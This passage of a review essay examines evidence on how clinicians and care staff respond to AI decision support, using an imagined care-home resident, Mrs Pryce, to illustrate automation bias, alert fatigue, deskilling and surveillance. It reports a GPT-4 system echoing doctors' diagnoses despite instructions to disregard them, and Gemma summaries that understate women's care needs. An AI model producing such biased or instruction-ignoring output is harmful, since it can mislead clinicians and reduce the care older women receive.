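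The list had the worst effect. Radiologists who saw it gave GPT-4's wrong first choice as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Some of the difference between the three formats may reflect the cases, because GPT-4 wasn't wrong about the same ones in each format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop thinking of others. A care-home program could have the same effect if it offers Mrs Pryce a walking aid, supervised walks or a room near the nurses' station, but not the option of continuing to walk to the garden alone.

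*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a finding that may explain much of this. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. If a falls program gives "two falls in March" as its reason, a nurse can check the accident book and see that both happened during a chest infection. A reason like "her walking pattern resembles that of people who fell" is much harder for the nurse to check. Either reason would satisfy a regulation that only required an explanation.

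There is little wider research on this question. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase trust, including in incorrect recommendations. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that a systematic review found 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer, but only three examined how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

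### When the software withholds its advice

Designers can also use selective prediction, in which software withholds advice that is likely to mislead and prompts the user to decide alone. Developers usually evaluate this with simulations, assuming that people will then decide as they would have without the software.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. The cases were patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. Each condition needs its own treatment, and the AI scored the likelihood of each from 0 to 100. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, at least one score was potentially misleading. One group of clinicians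 saw that score, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

For the conditions with misleading scores, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading score withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The second column gives the share of decisions about absent conditions in which clinicians treated the condition anyway. The third gives the share of real conditions they left untreated. Withholding the scores eliminated the extra needless treatments but didn't reduce the extra missed treatments. For a patient with pneumonia, the message was about as harmful as a misleading score, and Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

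Before starting, the clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so they should have known that the message was neutral. Jabbour and colleagues think some may still have taken the message to mean the condition was absent. The displayed scores may also have drawn attention away from the withheld one. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and already seems to explain why the patient can't breathe.

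Everyday experience of alarms probably makes this worse. When Mrs Pryce's bed sensor stays quiet all night, she has usually stayed in bed, and staff are right to assume so. But a night worker who has learned to take silence as a good sign will see much the same thing when a program is silent because it can't determine the answer.

Reassurance may be only part of the explanation. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a score than when they worked alone, which would be surprising if the message had reassured them. Some may have become less confident and held back from treating. Clearer wording, such as "pneumonia not assessed", might help clinicians who misread the message, but would do little for those who have lost confidence.

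Familiarity with decision support might help with both. Clinicians who had used it before missed treatments at a rate only 2 points higher when scores were withheld than when they had no AI, while the difference was 13 points for those who hadn't. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

The trial tested selective prediction under favourable conditions, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones. Software in real use has to estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones. The comparison with unaided work is less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because everyone did the unaided cases first and may have been more tired later.

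Another proposal is to show clinicians AI advice only when they are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team found that AI help did not improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists and that uncertain AI advice harmed their performance. Rajpurkar suggested using this approach for cases where the AI is not confident and letting the AI read the rest. This would spare clinicians a lot of bad advice, but a clinician who was confident and wrong would not see any advice that contradicted her.

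### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. The usual version for AI advice makes people record their own judgement first. For example, a nurse would watch Mrs Pryce walk and write down what she thought before the falls score appeared.

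In earlier experiments, forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Scoring a patient's risk of falling is a similar task because it also involves forecasting an event from incomplete information. If the nurse has no good way to estimate Mrs Pryce's chance of falling, she has little reason to stick to a guess she wrote down before seeing the AI's score.

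*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of doctors, one that saw an AI's analysis before answering and one that answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. The 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. In both groups, the AI could also summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

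In the trial, doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's output. The 3-point difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the other group.

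The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show whether making doctors commit to an answer first is better or worse when the AI is wrong. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so a doctor who adopted its answers without thinking would have scored well. This limits how far the result counts against making doctors commit themselves first.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it had already received the doctor's answers, even though its instructions were to disregard them. A nurse who types in her own view of Mrs Pryce and then asks for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back. Designers could avoid this by having the software produce its answer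 before it receives hers, and show her that answer only after she has entered her own.

Xu and colleagues compared showing people the AI's advice before and after they made their own judgement, using advice that was sometimes wrong. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. The share of lay people classed as deferential was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first, which could be due to chance. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group given written explanations. These results favour letting the human go first, but less clearly than Xu and colleagues claim, because their measure of deference is weak and the order had no clear effect on accuracy.

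Other research favours early advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite work in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect if doctors saw them afterwards. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. These results are compatible with the case for judging before seeing the advice, because when most advice is right, anything that makes people keep their first answer will lower average accuracy, even if it protects them from the occasional bad recommendation.

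Clinicians may not have much trouble keeping their correct answers after seeing AI advice, though. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, correct first answers rarely became wrong after clinicians saw the AI. Clinicians with AI included the right kidney diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it, but this was still well below the 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

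People can also keep their first judgement for a poor reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists read mammograms, then reassessed them with AI. When they changed the category, they often said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A nurse whose opinion matches the score may likewise feel she has confirmed it, without looking at Mrs Pryce again.

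In Everett's trial, cases took an average of 57 seconds longer when the doctor went first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. If a nurse's reviews also took 92 seconds longer each, reviewing 40 residents would take about an extra hour.

That hour would also give the home a record of what the nurse thought before she saw the score, which a list of accepted recommendations lacks. A manager could then see how often the score changed her mind, and in which direction. The record is useful only if she can write honestly. If her manager counts disagreements against her, she will learn to predict the score and write that down instead of her own view.

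### Training and warnings about error

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the software makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments with medical tasks. In the first, they told participants how reliable the AI was, stating it either as accuracy (such as "right 90% of the time") or as risk of error ("wrong 10% of the time"). Both versions contain the same information, but emphasising the risk of error did more to reduce the AI's influence on people's mistakes.

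This suggests that the warning light in the Pakistani trial, which came with a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy, might have worked better if that figure had been given as an error rate. Nobody has compared the two in that setting, and a warning may lose any effect it had in an experiment once staff have seen it beside every score for a year.

General warnings have had mixed results. Students in Skitka's study knew that their monitoring aid could be wrong and still missed events it failed to flag. Clinicians in Jabbour's study confirmed in writing that a withheld score meant nothing, then missed more treatments. Both groups had the right information beforehand, but it didn't help them identify which outputs to doubt. A warning about a specific case can do that if its source is reliable.

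Longer training has been tested less than its popularity suggests. It is still unclear how much the 20-hour course helped the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. A fair test would randomly assign staff to training or no training, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. Ideally, a third group would practise on cases from their own software and learn after each one whether the software was wrong. This might teach a nurse that the falls score is too high for people recovering from an infection, which is more useful than knowing that algorithms can be biased.

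### What the trials measured

These trials mostly scored people on whether they found the right diagnosis or treatment. The cases were photographs, scans and written histories, so participants usually had no patient to talk to. Almost none of the trials measured whether anyone asked what the patient wanted.

With a small change to the usual design, researchers could write cases in which the best choice depends on a preference that participants learn only if they ask, and count how many ask with and without AI advice. Such a trial could also detect whether a remedy that makes staff check the software more carefully leaves them less time for the resident.

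The table compares the remedies on what the trials did measure. "No figure" marks a result that the studies described here do not supply.

| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Following right advice | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and warning light | No separate figure; overall score up 7.6 points | No separate figure | No figure |
| Written explanation, lay people | More: accuracy fell 21.1 points, against 14.6 without it | More: accuracy rose 13.4 points, against 8.6 | No figure |
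| Step-by-step reasoning, radiologists | About the same as with a plain answer | Somewhat more | No figure; about 125 more words to read per case |
| List of five diagnoses, radiologists | More | Slightly less | No figure; about 145 more words to read per case |
| Withholding misleading scores | Fewer needless treatments, but no fewer missed ones | No figure | No figure |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Possibly less | No separate figure; overall accuracy about the same | 57 to 92 seconds per case |
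| Other cognitive forcing | Less in some tasks, no change for violence risk | No figure | No figure |
| Warning about risk of error | Less | No figure | No figure |
| Training course | No comparison with untrained staff | No comparison with untrained staff | 20 hours beforehand in one trial; no figure per case |

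## Studies of tools in daily use

Clinicians often followed wrong advice in the planted-error experiments, but at work they dismiss most medication warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for these warnings can exceed 90%. The concern that staff obey computers too readily does not explain why prescribers ignore them so often.

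### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

The usual explanation is alert fatigue. People who see warnings all day learn that few matter and begin to dismiss them without thinking. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes this as a shift from deliberate to habitual judgement. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports, and those with the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients and the least time.

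Dismissing alerts by habit can be reasonable. Suppose that two alerts in 100 matter and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. A doctor who reads them all needs 33 minutes to find those two. A doctor who dismisses them all is right 98 times, but missing the other two can harm those patients.

A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. According to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), an override may also mean that the alert was a duplicate, that it came at the wrong moment or that the clinician had a good reason to disagree. Some alerts have little to do with the patient. In a hospital survey, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), the alert that doctors found most problematic was a notice that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time. The second most problematic was a warning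 that the hospital would receive less money for prescriptions with too many drugs. The government introduced that payment rule to discourage overprescribing, which matters a great deal to older people, but a message about the hospital's income is a poor way to raise the subject.

Hospital logs also record some compliance as overrides. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 drug interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor kept the prescription but said they would do what the system advised. If they did, the patient still received the recommended precaution.

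Doctors respond differently to rarer and more specific warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients who break these drugs down slowly because of their genes. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, so doctors don't seem to have tired of the alerts.

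Doctors also seem to have used what they knew about the patient. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the published counts imply that they accepted about 96% when the patient had not. A patient who has already taken the drug without trouble is a plausible exception to the alert, and a doctor can ask her about it.

It is unclear how much harm the overrides do, partly because the benefit of the alerts is also uncertain. One review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the benefit to patients of interaction-checking software as unproven.

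The same clinicians might still follow a confident recommendation. When Mrs Pryce's doctor prescribes a tablet and an interaction alert appears, he has already made up his mind and can dismiss the alert with one click. When a program recommends sending her to hospital, he may not have formed a view yet, and he can accept the recommendation just as easily. In both cases he can judge the software by its past record instead of looking at Mrs Pryce. If the alerts are usually wrong and the recommendations usually right, this habit leads him to ignore a good alert and follow a bad recommendation. This explanation fits both the override rates and the experiments, but none of the studies described here followed the same clinicians through both situations.

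### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a system that gave recommendations as colour-coded alerts at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without it. As an officer filled in a patient's record, GPT-4o analysed the entries and gave feedback with a green light for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns. Officers were free to ignore the feedback.

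The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the result tended to favour the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment mattered because the clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

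The officers' records did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found an appropriate diagnosis in the notes were 74% higher with the AI, while the odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same chain of clinics, compared 39,849 visits and also found better notes and fewer errors. But officers in the trial could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may be the AI's own text. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, fits these records better than it fits patients' outcomes.

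Experts examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, whereas some medication alerts are almost always dismissed.

The experts thought that the officer's decision about the advice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Officers rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 decisions that the experts faulted were decisions to follow it, fully or in part. Since most of the advice was good, the officers had probably often left out something important. But they may also have had reasons that they didn't write down, such as a patient who could not pay for a test or did not want it.

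Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied. They never saw the AI's screen. Interviewers asked them about communication, thoroughness and clear explanations, but apparently not about whether they had a choice of treatment. Someone like Mrs Pryce would probably not have been in the trial, because it excluded people who could not consent due to impaired mental capacity, and only 1.5% of its patients were over 55.

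### A score built from nurses' worries

A hospital trial in the United States found much larger benefits from a different kind of system, the CONCERN Early Warning System, which predicts which patients are getting worse by analysing how nurses keep their records. As the University of Colorado Anschutz explains, nurses who are concerned about a patient change how they measure that patient. They may, for instance, take readings more often or at unusual times.

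*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021), which describes the CONCERN model, reports that nurses also write their concerns in the record, but other staff rarely see them. This wastes useful information, because a nurse's concern can be a valid reason to act before the patient's vital signs change. CONCERN turns the pattern of nurses' checks into an hourly risk score that the whole team can see.

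The trial lasted a year and included more than 60,000 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system reduced the risk of death by over 35% and the risk of sepsis by 7.5%, and shortened the average stay by more than half a day. The reduction in deaths is relative, so if 20 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, for example, a 35% reduction would mean seven fewer deaths.

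Patients monitored with CONCERN were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), had listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the outcomes the team hoped to reduce. The increase may partly explain how the system saved lives, if patients got there while treatment could still help. But some frail people would rather not go to intensive care, and the transfer rate doesn't show whether anyone asked them. The results also don't show how often a doctor saw a high score and disagreed with it.

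CONCERN is still the best example here of software that gives staff knowledge more weight. In the Australian care home, the workers who knew residents best had little say in decisions. A score based on their observations could bring their worries to the nurse or doctor who can act on them. But the score would have to use something the workers record, and a worker with no time for extra checks would leave no record of their worry. The score could also become less informative if staff waited for it to rise before looking more closely, because it depends on their observations.

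### Working again without the software

The main evidence that relying on software causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen.

Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

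Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the periods. Sánchez mentions the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends as possible explanations. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years, although doctors could perhaps start searching less carefully within weeks. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

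Pedersen and colleagues ran their own trial, in which 13 Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall found in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

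The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish study resembles a care home where nurses use a falls score for most residents and judge the rest themselves, while the Norwegian trial resembles one that has cancelled the scoring software.

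Other evidence is more reassuring but no stronger. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors might have improved in that time anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, but there were only six of them.

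All these doctors were searching a moving image for growths. A nurse who assesses Mrs Pryce also talks to her and watches her get out of a chair. It is unclear whether years of reading scores would make the nurse worse at those parts of the assessment.

### Bias in summaries of care records

Software can influence a decision before it recommends anything. When the council reviews Mrs Pryce's care, her social worker may have only an hour to read years of notes. A language model can condense the notes to a paragraph, but it also selects which facts the social worker sees first.

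In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, a study from the London School of Economics, Rickman (2025) tested whether such summaries depend on a person's gender. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's needs that social workers had written for a London council. Llama 3, a language model, then produced a second version of each that differed only in gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman left out records where the swap would make no sense, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences didn't match in number and length.

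Four models then summarised both versions of every record, at six maximum lengths. These models vary their wording between runs, so a difference within a single pair could be due to chance. But a consistent difference across hundreds of pairs had to come from the model, because both versions of each record contained the same facts.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but those from Gemma, a Google model released in 2024, did. Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more related to mental health. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were for men. In one pair of summaries, the man had a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was independent "despite her limitations". In another, the man had received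 hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the woman had suffered "subsequent health complications".

Gemma's errors were mostly omissions. Rickman checked the summaries from all four models for any of 54 medical terms that were absent from the original records, and found 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities. So a social worker who checks the woman's summary for mistakes may well find none, because the woman did have health complications. To notice what is missing, the social worker would have to read the full record, which the summary was supposed to spare her. Even then she would not see the bias, because she approves one summary at a time and the male version exists only in Rickman's experiment. A council or a developer could find it by comparing hundreds of such pairs.

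Rickman did not test whether the wording changes how much care people receive. Councils allocate care by need, so a description that understates a woman's needs could plausibly reduce or delay the help she gets. A social worker who meets her may correct the impression, though Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect this to remove the effect entirely. The results apply only to particular small models and to notes of up to 500 words. Newer models need their own tests, which Llama 3's result shows a model can pass.

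The gender-swap method also misses details that a model leaves out for both genders, so a model that left out Mrs Pryce's love of the garden would pass if it also left out a man's. Such details might lead a social worker to plan a very different week for someone. For example, from the same record, an older model in the study, BART, produced one summary in which a man had made new friends and enjoyed singing, and another in which a woman needed help with basic care and was at "risk of wandering".

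### What logs and outcomes leave out

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) analysed an alert about treating high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 179 of those overrides, nearly a quarter, the doctor chose the reason "will discuss with patient". A manager who wants a low override rate would count these as failures, even though shared decision-making requires talking to the patient first. The log doesn't record whether the conversation took place or what the patient wanted.

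Accepted recommendations are even harder to interpret, because people seldom have to give a reason for accepting one. If Mrs Pryce's nurse approves a plan that ends her garden walks, the nurse may have watched her walk and agreed with the plan, or may have clicked without reading it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to look at several measures, including response times and the reasons for overrides, instead of a single override rate. Response times can expose the worst cases, such as approval after two seconds, which is too little time to read a care plan. But a nurse who takes two minutes may have been considering the plan or answering a call bell.

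Outcome data have a similar gap. If Mrs Pryce stops going to the garden and doesn't fall, the home's figures show an accepted recommendation and a good result, even if she asks for her coat every afternoon. The home could add a box to the record for what she said about the plan, which would help if staff asked her and wrote down her answer. But a busy nurse could fill in the box as automatically as doctors dismiss medication alerts.

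## What residents, families and staff report

We can learn what Mrs Pryce and her nurse thought of the plan that ended the garden walks only by asking them. Researchers have interviewed care staff, relatives and a few residents about AI tools that recommend care, but many of these people had never used one and were responding to an interviewer's description. They can say what they hope for and fear from such a tool, but they are probably much worse at predicting how they would treat it after two years of use.

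### What Dutch care professionals expected

For *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care*, Lukkien, Stolwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 professionals in the Netherlands by video call. Thirteen were nurses, six coordinated care, three worked with data and two handled alarms. The interviewers described two imaginary dashboards. One collected readings from sensors in an older person's home and marked them red, orange or green. The other also predicted events such as falls and recommended what to do.

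Participants hoped that such a system would pick up slow changes that visiting staff miss, spare them from reading large amounts of data, and help temporary workers who don't know the client. One nurse said that staff now go by gut feeling, which is often correct, but that they could use data to check "what is really the case".

Another nurse gave the example of an autistic man who often goes to his room because he feels good there and would otherwise be overstimulated. The system would report that he rarely leaves his room and is at risk of loneliness, and a care worker might find that convincing. To catch the mistake, someone would have to know why he goes there, because checking the sensor would only confirm that it had his location right.

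Participants also feared that staff would stop thinking for themselves, that families would press for action on every warning, and that disagreeing would become difficult. One nurse asked how far a professional would "still have the right" to see a case differently, and worried that insurers might stop paying for care provided without the technology.

A colleague expected care coordinators to benefit if everyone shared the same information, because they would no longer feel solely responsible for hard decisions such as reducing someone's care. But a client whose hours are cut might then find it harder to get anyone to answer for the decision.

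Lukkien and colleagues group the participants' conditions for accepting such systems under seven headings:

- Staff and clients regularly discuss which data to collect, and why.
- The system points out problems but leaves the response to people.
- New functions arrive gradually, as trust and experience grow.
- The system suits the particular client and the particular worker.
- Training and design counteract bias and narrow thinking.
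- Staff can correct the system and help to improve it.
- Using it becomes a routine part of the work.

Some of these conditions would be hard to meet together. Participants wanted freedom to depart from the system's advice, but a data specialist wanted to make it impossible for staff to work around an algorithm. In that specialist's organisation, the practitioner in charge and a manager must discuss every client the algorithm flags. Staff still decide, and the meeting may help them notice things they would have missed. But a nurse who disagrees with a flag has to defend that view to a manager, while there is no such meeting about a client the algorithm fails to flag.

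Some participants suggested showing several possible responses so that staff don't fixate on one, though a list of options had the opposite effect on the American radiologists who used GPT-4. It seems safer to let staff tell the system when a client absolutely refuses physiotherapy, as another nurse requested, so that it stops recommending the treatment and looks for the next best option.

Sixteen of the 24 participants had a formal role in bringing digital technology into their organisations, and the interviews were part of a project to develop a dashboard like the simpler one. The participants were probably more favourable to the technology than most care workers, so their worries are harder to dismiss as resistance to change. However, the interviewers asked directly about risks, so the number of fears participants listed is weak evidence of how much each one troubled them.

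### Families at the end of life

*Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care* (Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine hospice staff and 30 family caregivers of American hospice patients with dementia. Again, most were imagining the tools, which included chatbots, symptom monitors and algorithms that identify people who might need hospice care. About half had never intentionally used AI. Only three caregivers had used it for caregiving, and two staff members at work.

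Many caregivers wanted quick answers more than recommendations. One had filmed a relative's breathing at night to show the nurse, and thought they might have learned sooner from AI whether it was a cause for concern. Others wanted help keeping track of medicines and visits. Two said they would still want a human to assess the patient and confirm any judgement the AI made.

One caregiver would trust a tool that the hospice team recommended because the team "almost gave their seal of approval". That trust is sensible if the team has tested the tool or helped to choose it. But in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a 2026 survey by a nursing website, only 19% of nurses believed that nurses had meaningful input into choosing such tools. Another 40% said they had none, and the rest weren't sure. A website's survey is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that families may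 sometimes trust a choice their nurse didn't make.

Hospice staff worried that software would take people with dementia literally. One feared that a program listening to conversations would record a confused remark in the notes as evidence of abuse. But a program that discounted what people with dementia say could leave out a true report of abuse, which would be worse for some patients. A nurse who hears such a remark can ask the family what it might refer to, or check for bruises.

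Two nurses thought families might take an algorithm's suggestion of hospice care to mean the doctors had given up. A music therapist wanted patients and families to know when staff were using AI, and ideally to be able to refuse it.

The caregivers were a fairly narrow group. About three-quarters had a university degree, 80% were White, and all had joined a trial for people with concerns about managing a patient's pain. Oh and colleagues didn't interview any patients.

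### From an alert to a locked door

Some people can already describe sensors from experience. According to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (2025), hospitals and nursing homes are gradually introducing radar, laser and mattress sensors, and staff shortages are speeding this up.

Suppose Mrs Pryce's care home installs a sensor that sounds when she falls or gets out of bed at night. In a month it sounds once for a fall, three times for trips to the toilet and five times for nothing. Software counts all nine alerts and raises her falls score, which moves her into a category of residents who may walk only with supervision. On most afternoons nobody is free to supervise her, so staff keep the garden door locked. Nobody decided that she should give up the garden, and each step probably seemed reasonable to whoever took it.

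None of the studies described here followed a resident through the whole sequence, so it is unclear how often it happens, but there is evidence about parts of it. In *Wie ältere Menschen durch KI-gestützte Gesundheitstechnologien lernen* ("How older people learn through AI-supported health technologies"), Lehner, Gallistl and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten residents of two Austrian homes that used AI fall sensors and a robot seal, and spent 75 hours observing there. One woman said that staff sometimes burst in to ask what had happened when she was sitting watching television. If software counted those alarms as evidence about her, her score would rise even though she had only been watching television.

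The people who respond to a high score often have reasons to be cautious, and little to gain from the dignity of risk, which mainly benefits the resident. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* (van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters, 2025) reviewed 31 studies from nursing homes and similar settings. Nursing staff rated residents' safety above their experience of freedom, possibly because staff feared blame for injuries. Relatives often put safety above privacy and freedom of movement. Managers saw that monitoring data could help them defend a home against families' allegations of negligence.

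The worst possibility described in the University of Essex report *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage* (Crowther and McGregor, 2022) is a home where technology locks the door when someone tries to leave alone or at an unscheduled time. Crowther and McGregor argue that this could amount to detention in all but name. Their title adapts a remark by the British judge Lady Hale, who wrote in a 2014 case that "a gilded cage is still a cage", meaning that comfortable living arrangements make no difference to whether a person is free to leave. By the same reasoning, a resident whom sensors keep safe indoors may still have lost her liberty.

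Crowther and McGregor mostly describe the potential of such technology rather than measure its effects. They also think it could help people stay out of care homes, and be safe without giving up their liberty or privacy. Much depends on who decides to use it and for what purpose.

The sensor in Mrs Pryce's case could equally be a reason to unlock the door. If it told a care worker when she went outside, and a pendant called for help if she fell, she could walk alone and staff could still reach her. *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents* (2024) cites a study in which Dutch care professionals saw surveillance technology as a way to give residents more freedom. The paper itself found that residents with dementia who had more freedom of movement tended to have better health, although staff may also allow more freedom to residents who are healthier to begin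 with.

*The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* (Johnson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with eight residents of two long-term care facilities in Missouri and Arizona. Four of the residents had dementia, and all eight had lived for 9 to 12 months with a radar sensor in the ceiling and a pendant that detected movement. Most found the monitoring reassuring. A resident called Eliza, who had already hurt herself in falls, was sorry that the study was ending and she would lose the equipment. Murray, who had poor eyesight, thought an alert was useful if it brought somebody, but added, "I think I'd have to have a human."

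For these residents, an alert was a way to get help. In Mrs Pryce's case, it also became evidence for restricting her. A home can allow the first use and rule out the second, for instance by deciding in advance that someone will go to her room after an alert, but that her care plan cannot change until a person has talked to her about it.

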